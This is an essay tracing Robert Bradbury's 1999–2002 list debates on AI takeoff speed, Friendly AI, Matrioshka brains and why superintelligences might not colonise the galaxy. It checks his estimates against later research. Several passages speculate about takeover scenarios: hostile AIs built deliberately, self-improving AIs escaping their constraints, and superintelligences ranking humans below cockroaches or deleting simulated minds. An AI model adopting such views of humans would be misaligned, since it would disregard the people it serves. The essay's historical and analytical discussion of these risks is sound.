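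Three days after the thousand-year remark, Bradbury gave an estimate that suggests the opposite. Corbin had said he had no idea how much matter an AI would need for prolonged progress. Bradbury answered with the example of an asteroid "1 km" in size. He multiplied its volume, which he took as 4.2 × 10¹⁵ cubic centimetres, by 10⁵ brain equivalents per cubic centimetre and got 4.2 × 10²⁰ human brains. His volume is that of a sphere with a radius of 1 kilometre, whereas an asteroid 1 kilometre across would give about 5 × 10¹⁹ brains.

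Bradbury called his total "a scary figure". He noted that power and cooling would reduce it, but he did not say by how much. The reduction is enormous. At 10 watts per brain, the sunlight falling on the larger asteroid at the Earth's distance from the Sun would run only about 400 million brains. If machines spread the rock into thin collectors weighing a kilogram per square metre, as Bradbury had assumed for Mercury, the collectors would catch enough light for about 10¹⁵ brains. That is still more than 100,000 for every person alive in 2002.

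He seems unlikely to have settled on a slow singularity, since the thousand-year figure appears only once, with no calculation behind it. But he did pay more attention to obstacles over several posts. In August 1999 he expected an SI within months of the first assembler. By July 2000 he was writing about the shortage of designs, and in 2002 about hardware and human resistance. These obstacles could delay a takeoff considerably, but they would not slow it much once an AI had got past them.

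### Would a friendly AI be enough?

In his January post, Bradbury wrote that he was "deeply suspicious" of any argument that only benevolent AIs could arise. He reasoned that most humans have some built-in empathy and that an AI might have none. He expected serious problems if malevolent AIs were as easy to make as friendly ones.

He chose a bad example. Four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he imagined a tenth of the world's Muslims lending their computers to a project to evolve an AI that would serve a militant movement. He had no evidence that anywhere near that many people would support such a movement. Some group might still build a hostile AI on purpose, even without that many supporters.

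He had raised a different difficulty on 9 September 2001, after watching an episode of the television series *Stargate SG-1* in which self-copying mechanical spiders overrun a galaxy. Yudkowsky hoped to build a "Friendly AI", which would remain beneficial to humans as it improved itself. List members discussed a version called the Sysop, which would stop anyone inside its society from doing serious harm. Bradbury (2001), in *Astro/Nano*, pointed out that the Sysop could not stop somebody outside that society from inventing a mindless replicator. He wondered whether "a relatively endless supply of creative mistakes" would doom intelligence altogether.

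Yudkowsky (2001) replied the same day, saying that Bradbury was asking for perfection, which was probably impossible. He thought the proper question was whether a Friendly superintelligence would be worse at fighting off invaders than another kind, and he saw no reason why it should be. "Friendly does not mean cute", he wrote. He also thought that one superintelligence should do at least as well as a group of them, because it could imitate a group, while a group might not manage to act like a single superintelligence.

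Yudkowsky was right that this is not a special flaw in Friendly AI, but he did not address one possible disadvantage. An AI that has to keep people safe while it fights has fewer options than one that doesn't care about them. Freitas's paper gives some reasons for optimism about defenders in general. They can stockpile machines in advance, they don't have to copy themselves during the fight, and wrecking a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. But once the attackers have stopped multiplying and begun to destroy, only the stockpile remains a full advantage. Replicators from another star could already be at that stage when they arrive.

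Leitl's doubts about Friendly AI went further than Bradbury's. When Corbin wrote in May 2002 that AIs needed a built-in incentive to be "reasonably nice to humans", Leitl answered that this was not enough. He thought the list of constraints would have to be watertight, because an AI growing by many orders of magnitude could develop in countless ways, most of them unfriendly. He did not see how Yudkowsky's project could succeed. He also expected a population of competing AIs, which natural selection would shape whatever their designers intended. His remedy was to make the transition as gradual as possible.

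Bradbury's remedy was "careful open source review" of any project to build a concentrated AI. He thought this would give people "a fighting chance", though it would not guarantee success. It would also help with the problem Corbin had raised, since outsiders might notice a fault that the AI's contented owners had missed.

### How the forecasts turned out

The singularity did not come in 2006 or in 2016. Bradbury's hardware forecasts were more accurate, though how accurate depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. By late 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L was running at about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for a human brain but far less than the 10¹⁷ that Yudkowsky used. Around 2013 a thousand-dollar graphics card could do about 4 × 10¹² operations a second, so a small group would have needed 25 cards to reach Moravec's figure and 25,000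 to reach Yudkowsky's. No self-evolving AI had appeared by 2015, and large companies rather than small groups went on to build the leading systems.

The software ceiling is harder to judge. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the computation *F* used to train it:

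*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from families of models that shared the same methods, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to train a model of a given capability.

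At that rate, software improves a hundredfold, Bradbury's upper limit, in a little over two and a half years. Ho and colleagues also estimate that with training computation held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with a total rise of 0.55 at the frontier. Their estimates are very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year depending on the model family. Still, the central estimate suggests that a permanent hundredfold limit is too low.

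It does not refute him, because he was asking how much more intelligence an AI could get out of the machine it was already running on. Training efficiency is about the cost of producing a model, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better training data as part of it, along with better algorithms. A model can become cheaper to train and more expensive to run. This matters more now that "reasoning" models do a lot of extra computation before they answer. A commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* noted that this separates the cost of using a model from the cost of training it.

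Evidence from Anthropic has the same limitation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new records. Methods clearly matter a great deal, but reinforcement learning also takes hardware, so these gains did not come from software alone.

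Researchers also need hardware to find better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. By this formula, a hundred times as much AI labour on the same computers would speed up progress about 13 times. Limited hardware would therefore slow a takeoff without capping it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a stricter model that rules out a runaway improvement in software alone, but the model assumes that result, so it isn't independent support for Bradbury.

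His confidence in warning signs now looks less justified. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the testing organisation METR has found the relevant abilities improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Specialists disagree even about the trends they can measure. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities, and there is no agreed explanation.

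AI developers still depend on people for hardware, as Bradbury said they would, but people have been eager to supply it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Bradbury had expected the owners of the machines to shut the AI down. So far they have behaved more as Corbin predicted, and kept supplying hardware to an AI they are happy with.

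## What did he think posthuman minds would be like?

Bradbury expected the greatest minds of the future to surround whole stars, think slowly for their size and stay where they were. He based this on the limits set by heat and the speed of light. Those limits would apply to aliens too, so the same reasoning helped him explain why astronomers haven't found any. He was much less definite about how such minds would treat smaller ones.

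### Where the Matrioshka brain came from

In May 2004 Bradbury told a list member named Gennady how the idea had come together. Members of the private list had already discussed the Jupiter brain, and Sandberg and Bradbury were both exploring the limits of computing between 1997 and 1999. The idea also drew on the work of two physicists. In December 1959 Richard Feynman lectured on how small machines could be, and in June 1960 Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star and use all its light. As far as Bradbury knew, neither man had combined the two ideas.

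Bradbury used Drexler's work on molecular machines to combine them into the nested shells of the Matrioshka brain. He also drew on his education in microbiology, where one organism often lives off what another produces. He chose the name "Matrioshka" because he had read that "black holes" owed much of their popularity to a good name. He and a Russian assistant searched the Lenin Library in Moscow, which he called "a temple to knowledge", to find out what Soviet scientists had made of Dyson's proposal.

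Dyson had meant a swarm of separate objects in their own orbits. In *HISTORY*, Bradbury (1999) blamed a *Science News* reporter for calling the swarm a "ball", after which physicists argued that a solid ball would be impossible or unstable. In 1985 the astronomer Michael Papagiannis claimed that separate structures could catch only 1% of a star's light. Bradbury suspected that Papagiannis had imagined small planets with enough gravity for people to live on. Thin collectors that power computers need much less material than such planets.

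### How the shells would work

Each shell would consist of orbiting computers, with heat-resistant carbides near the star and superconductors far out. A shell that is neither warming nor cooling must radiate as much power as it receives. If its outer surface is a perfect radiator,

*L* = 4π*r*²σ*T*⁴

Here *L* is the star's output, *r* is the shell's radius and *T* is its temperature above absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. For the Sun, *L* is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A shell at 300 K, about room temperature, would have a radius of 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light would take 29 minutes to cross it from side to side. At 30 K, the radius would be 172 times that distance and the crossing would take 48 hours. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) gives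 almost the same radii.

The colder shell has 10,000 times the area. All the planets spread over it, including the hydrogen in Jupiter, would provide about a third of a kilogram per square metre, so Bradbury thought builders would run short of material before energy.

In July 1999 Bradbury declared the Jupiter brain obsolete. He argued that a computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that a solid one would spend most of its energy pumping coolant. He thought a single shell around the star might use about 30% of its energy, and a nest of shells, called a Matrioshka brain, 80% to 90%. He estimated that a Matrioshka brain would have 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ times the capacity of the whole human population. For six billion people, that is equivalent to 6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ human brains, consistent with the figure of 10²⁵ he gave for a superintelligence a month later. Communication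 within a Matrioshka brain would be slower, and he granted that a Jupiter brain might solve some problems faster.

Nesting turns out to be less useful than he thought. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the astronomer Jason Wright starts from Landauer's limit. Erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the computer's temperature, so a colder computer can erase more bits with each joule. If the computers worked exactly at this limit, one cold outer shell could do as much computation as the whole nest. Inner shells would add only upkeep, and they would reduce the total computation if the engines powering the computers were imperfect.

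The answer changes for computers that use far more energy than the minimum, as all existing ones do. The amount of computing then depends mainly on how much power runs through them. They turn that power back into heat, and the next shell can use most of it again. In Wright's example, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K extract 3.56 times the star's output as useful work, whereas a single shell can only extract less than the star's output. Bradbury's "optimal" architecture therefore suits inefficient computers and loses its advantage as their energy use approaches the minimum.

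Wei Dai had raised another difficulty in December 1999, that every computer in the design would heat all the others. Bradbury replied that his shells radiated only outwards. An ordinary hot surface radiates from both sides, so this would take special engineering. Wright deals with the problem by assuming optical circulators, devices that send light along different paths depending on which way it is travelling.

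### How big should a mind be?

List member Jeff Davis asked that same month whether there must be a best size for a brain, since a bigger one can think more complicated thoughts but thinks them more slowly. Bradbury agreed that growth brought diminishing returns. He suggested that a mind has to think fast enough to survive in its surroundings and perhaps fast enough to keep up with its peers. Surviving probably requires less speed than keeping up. A solitary SI that could keep itself entertained might not try to keep up, and it could suspend itself for long periods, using energy only to repair damage from cosmic rays.

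Davis favoured one very cold, planet-sized computer bathed in liquid hydrogen or helium. Bradbury answered that at a star's full power such a machine would use more than 99.999% of its energy to pump coolant, though he didn't show the calculation. He thought a group of cold planetoids could work at much lower power, and might even be a good design for some purposes, because the structure of the human brain suggests that communication may matter more than computation. He also recalled that Sandberg had distinguished cold, slow computers that make few errors from hot, fast ones that make many. A Matrioshka brain would have layers of both kinds. Bradbury thought the best architecture depended on the problem.

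Wright's results show how quickly the returns diminish. Around a single star, the amount of computing possible at Landauer's limit grows only as the fourth root of a large shell's mass, so doubling the mass gives about 20% more computing.

Bradbury's largest example gains even less cooling for its added size. In 2002 he wrote that a brain radiating at the temperature of the cosmic background, the faint radiation that fills all space at 2.7 K, would be several light-years across. The simple formula gives only two-thirds of a light-year, but the background also warms the shell, so the shell must be larger or slightly hotter. At three light-years across, it would be about 0.03 degrees warmer than the background and would need roughly ten times the area of a shell at 3 K to run 8% cooler.

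### Why stay at home?

Bradbury relied on these limits when he argued with Billy Brown in November 1999. Brown thought that if SIs existed, they would already have reshaped the universe, because more matter and energy help with any goal. He also thought that the speed of light slowed only calculations that had to run in sequence, and that sending a few grams of machinery to another star would take almost no energy compared with a star's output.

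Bradbury replied that new computers on the outside of a cloud must get rid of the heat from inside as well as their own. He said the computers in the outer shells would be hundreds of kilometres apart if each passed 100 kilowatts through a cubic centimetre. At the background temperature, each would need a radiator about 180 kilometres on a side, so his figure is about right.

Bradbury thought a second star would help an SI only with problems that divide into separate pieces. If half its uploads moved there, the SI would face "one huge telephone bill" and coordinated thought would become very slow. A distant mind that could modify itself might also abandon the mission it had been given. He compared the rest of the galaxy to the last crumb on a plate, which people usually leave once they have eaten enough.

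He suggested that SIs might grow to their local limits and then go to sleep until more material formed or something worth watching happened. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković later developed a related idea in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). They propose that civilisations may instead be waiting for the universe to cool, which could let them do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy.

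Brown was right about problems that can be split into parts. By Wright's fourth-root rule, two stars with half the material each would together compute nearly 70% more than one star with all of it. Bradbury's argument holds only if almost every SI cares mainly about problems that can't be split up.

He argued for such uniformity on the grounds that parts of an SI would share so much knowledge that they would grow alike, as married people are said to do, until their differences were no more than "fashion statements". But this argument works only where communication is fast, and his case against colonisation is that communication between stars is slow. Physics might push separate SIs towards the same hardware without giving them the same goals.

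Mike Lorrey had made the opposite objection in July. He thought a society might fill its solar system with habitats and never need computers more than ten or a hundred times as intelligent as a person. He argued that growth could stop because education and long life reduce birth rates. Bradbury had cited Dyson's estimate that even 1% growth a year would raise human power use to the Sun's entire output in about 3,000 years. He also thought that one contented society would prove little, since the civilisations that took the most resources and held them longest should be in the majority.

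This is hard to reconcile with what he told Brown four months later. If natural selection favours whoever takes the most, it should also favour those who settle the next star, even if the parent gains nothing from it. By April 2000 Bradbury was no longer relying on diminishing returns alone to explain an uncolonised galaxy. He also suggested that intelligent technological life might be very rare, or that advanced civilisations might leave others alone out of morality or a taste for diversity.

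### Engineered galaxies

The argument resumed in September 2002 over a Hubble photograph of Hoag's Object, a galaxy with a compact core and a separate ring of young, massive stars. Sandberg said it reminded him of his idea for "really big Jupiter brains". Their builders would drop some of a galaxy's stars into the core, turn them into neutronium (matter as dense as a neutron star), and keep the rest in high orbits as fuel. He was half joking. He thought the core looked like a normal galaxy, "but maybe that is just the biege casing".

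Bradbury took the idea of posthumans moving stars around more seriously than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky told him that the idea was anthropomorphic, and that posthumans would either ignore stars or turn them into something else. He expected an engineered galaxy to become a dense clump of computronium, and its probes to reach the Earth before the light from the finished work did.

Bradbury answered the next morning that neutron-star or black-hole matter might make the densest computers, but that nobody had shown how to get useful information out. This objection is serious for a black hole but weaker for a neutron star, which emits radiation. He suggested that the ring of massive stars might be used to breed heavy elements for computronium, at a safe distance from the core. He also supposed that probes would travel at a tenth of the speed of light, which would give astronomers plenty of time to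 see a transformed galaxy before anything arrived from it.

At the distance Bradbury gave for Hoag's Object, 600 million light-years, such probes would need 6 billion years. Yudkowsky could be right only if the probes' head start made up for their travelling slower than light, which would require extremely fast probes or a very slow transformation of the galaxy. If the transformation took 120,000 years, about the time light needs to cross the galaxy, the probes would have to travel at more than 99.98% of the speed of light. If it took ten million years, they would need about 98.4%.

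Bradbury mainly doubted that seeding distant galaxies would be worthwhile. The senders would wait many millions of years for news, and their "spawn" might later compete with them for resources. Too weak an attack might leave only "one really annoyed species with a very long memory". He conceded to Leitl that one civilisation might colonise and control a single galaxy, but thought it unlikely that one could do so across many.

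Leitl replied that the universe was "less cerebrally oriented" and had only sex on its mind. The next day he asked for a mechanism that would make a whole world stop breeding, "Suddenly. Sustainably." This is the weak point in Bradbury's case, because even if expansion is a bad investment, someone might still make it, and one exception could spread a very long way.

Yudkowsky gave a moral reason to expand. An altruistic civilisation would want to rescue people living in worse conditions and exchange knowledge with its equals. It would also want to stop hostile superintelligences from arising, so it would need to know what was happening to all the matter it could reach. He thought it more anthropomorphic to expect such beings to "sit and contemplate" their own navels. His point about hostile minds makes Bradbury's fear of competitors a reason to expand before they do, although the probes themselves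 could become competitors.

Sandberg eventually disagreed with Bradbury about feasibility. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that humanity could probably launch an intergalactic colonisation project in the foreseeable future, and that millions of galaxies are close enough for someone there to have reached us already. That makes the apparent absence of visitors harder to explain, but it doesn't settle whether a civilisation would gain anything by sending them.

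### What the 2006 paper kept

Ćirković and Bradbury presented much of this in an academic paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006). They began with the historian Steven Dick's principle that civilisations will improve intelligence wherever they can. Sandberg had posted the abstract of Dick's paper to the list in August 2003.

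Ćirković and Bradbury propose that advanced civilisations move towards the cold edge of the galaxy, where each joule can do more computing. They compare such a civilisation to a city-state rather than the colonial empire that other writers had imagined. They kept the argument from the list debates that communication delays make it pointless to scatter one mind among the stars. They also kept the idea that SIs might leave younger civilisations alone, and added a selfish reason to do so, since newcomers might stumble on a better computer design by "dumb luck".

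Bradbury had changed his mind about stars. When Brown called them wasteful, he had replied that they might be the best way to make heavy elements. In the paper, he and Ćirković call them "appallingly inefficient" and suggest that advanced civilisations would rather start with raw hydrogen and helium and control the fusion themselves. Bradbury had also become more doubtful about engineered galaxies. He and Ćirković assume that engineering on a scale much larger than a planetary system will always be difficult, and cite the lack of visible examples in other galaxies as support.

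Moving would bring only a small benefit on the paper's own figures. Near the Sun, starlight and background radiation together would keep a large black object at about 3.5 K. Moving it beyond all starlight would cool it to 2.7 K and allow about 27% more computing per joule. A shell at 30 K around its own star would gain almost nothing, because its temperature depends on that star. Exploding stars are also rarer at the edge, which the paper gives as another reason to leave.

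They predict that radio searches of nearby stars will find nothing, and recommend looking for waste heat in the infrared. Radio silence would fit both their theory and an empty galaxy. In June 2025, a group of researchers met at MIT to discuss star-powered minds. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) cites Wright's view that very cold shells are an inefficient use of effort, and takes the usual temperature range to be from about 100 K to an upper limit between 1,000 K and 3,000 K. Machines in that range would be smaller and hotter than the outer layers of Bradbury's.

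### How would they treat the rest of us?

In August 1999 Bradbury argued that any superintelligences that already existed could have destroyed humanity, so they must have an interest in sparing it. He suggested they might want to see people "grow up" into a "good" superintelligence. He wondered whether a good one would keep its humanity and upload everyone, or leave the passions behind and become pure thought. He added that human preferences wouldn't matter, because the superintelligences could enforce their own.

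He left out the possibility that an SI would be indifferent to us, which his later arguments make quite likely. If interstellar travel isn't worth the trouble, an SI could leave the Earth alone without caring about it. The 2006 paper adds that distant civilisations would see the solar system as it was before human civilisation began.

In the posts traced so far, Bradbury comes closest to weighing existing lives against faster progress in a July 1999 exchange with Lorrey. Bradbury had joked that if he got an assembler first, he wouldn't stop until he had made about 10²⁰ copies of himself. Lorrey answered that stone-age cultures still exist alongside modern ones, and threatened to "nuke" him if he rejected an objective morality of survival and coexistence.

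In *SETSIs*, Bradbury (1999) accepted that he should not hinder Lorrey's survival, but asked whether he also had to promote it and how much of his own resources that would take. He predicted that people who embraced the technology would survive and that "everyone else eventually dies off". He thought an SI might preserve a human culture for the sake of diversity, which he said he had always favoured, but it would have to care a great deal to save that culture from the dying Sun. He considered an AI's morality an open question, though he thought an AI might at least follow its moral code more reliably than people follow theirs.

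His transhumanism was therefore mostly a personal wish combined with a forecast. He felt limited by his biology and wanted to "break out", and he would let others refuse. He was less careful about how he connected the wish and the forecast. He asked Lorrey which kind of mind survives longest and then which kind Lorrey would choose, as if long survival settled what is worth becoming.

In March 2001 Nick Bostrom wrote that if the beings in a simulation are conscious, their well-being counts as much as that of people with biological brains. Bradbury objected, "they aren't *real* to me!" He thought consciousness came in degrees and that a superintelligence would rank humans far below cockroaches. In his view, a superintelligence from a culture that valued information above self-awareness might delete its simulated people once they stopped being useful. This didn't answer Bostrom's point that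 being simulated makes no moral difference. Bradbury was describing how a greater mind might rank a lesser one, and a low rank would not make the lesser mind's suffering unreal.

He also told Bostrom that advanced civilisations might differ over whether to allow such simulations, which was a retreat from the uniformity he had defended against Brown.

In the September 2002 debate he asked whether it was "extropic" to turn oneself into a form of computronium that could never pass on its discoveries. He raised the same worry about an AI that could never explain its reasons to a human, and thought this might make it an "exclusive" path, perhaps at odds with statements on racism that the Extropy Institute's board was discussing. The cases are different, since an AI that baffles humans can still talk to its equals. More's definition of extropy concerns only the system itself, so even a mind that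 never communicated could be highly extropic. Bradbury evidently also wanted discoveries to be shared, but he left his question unanswered.
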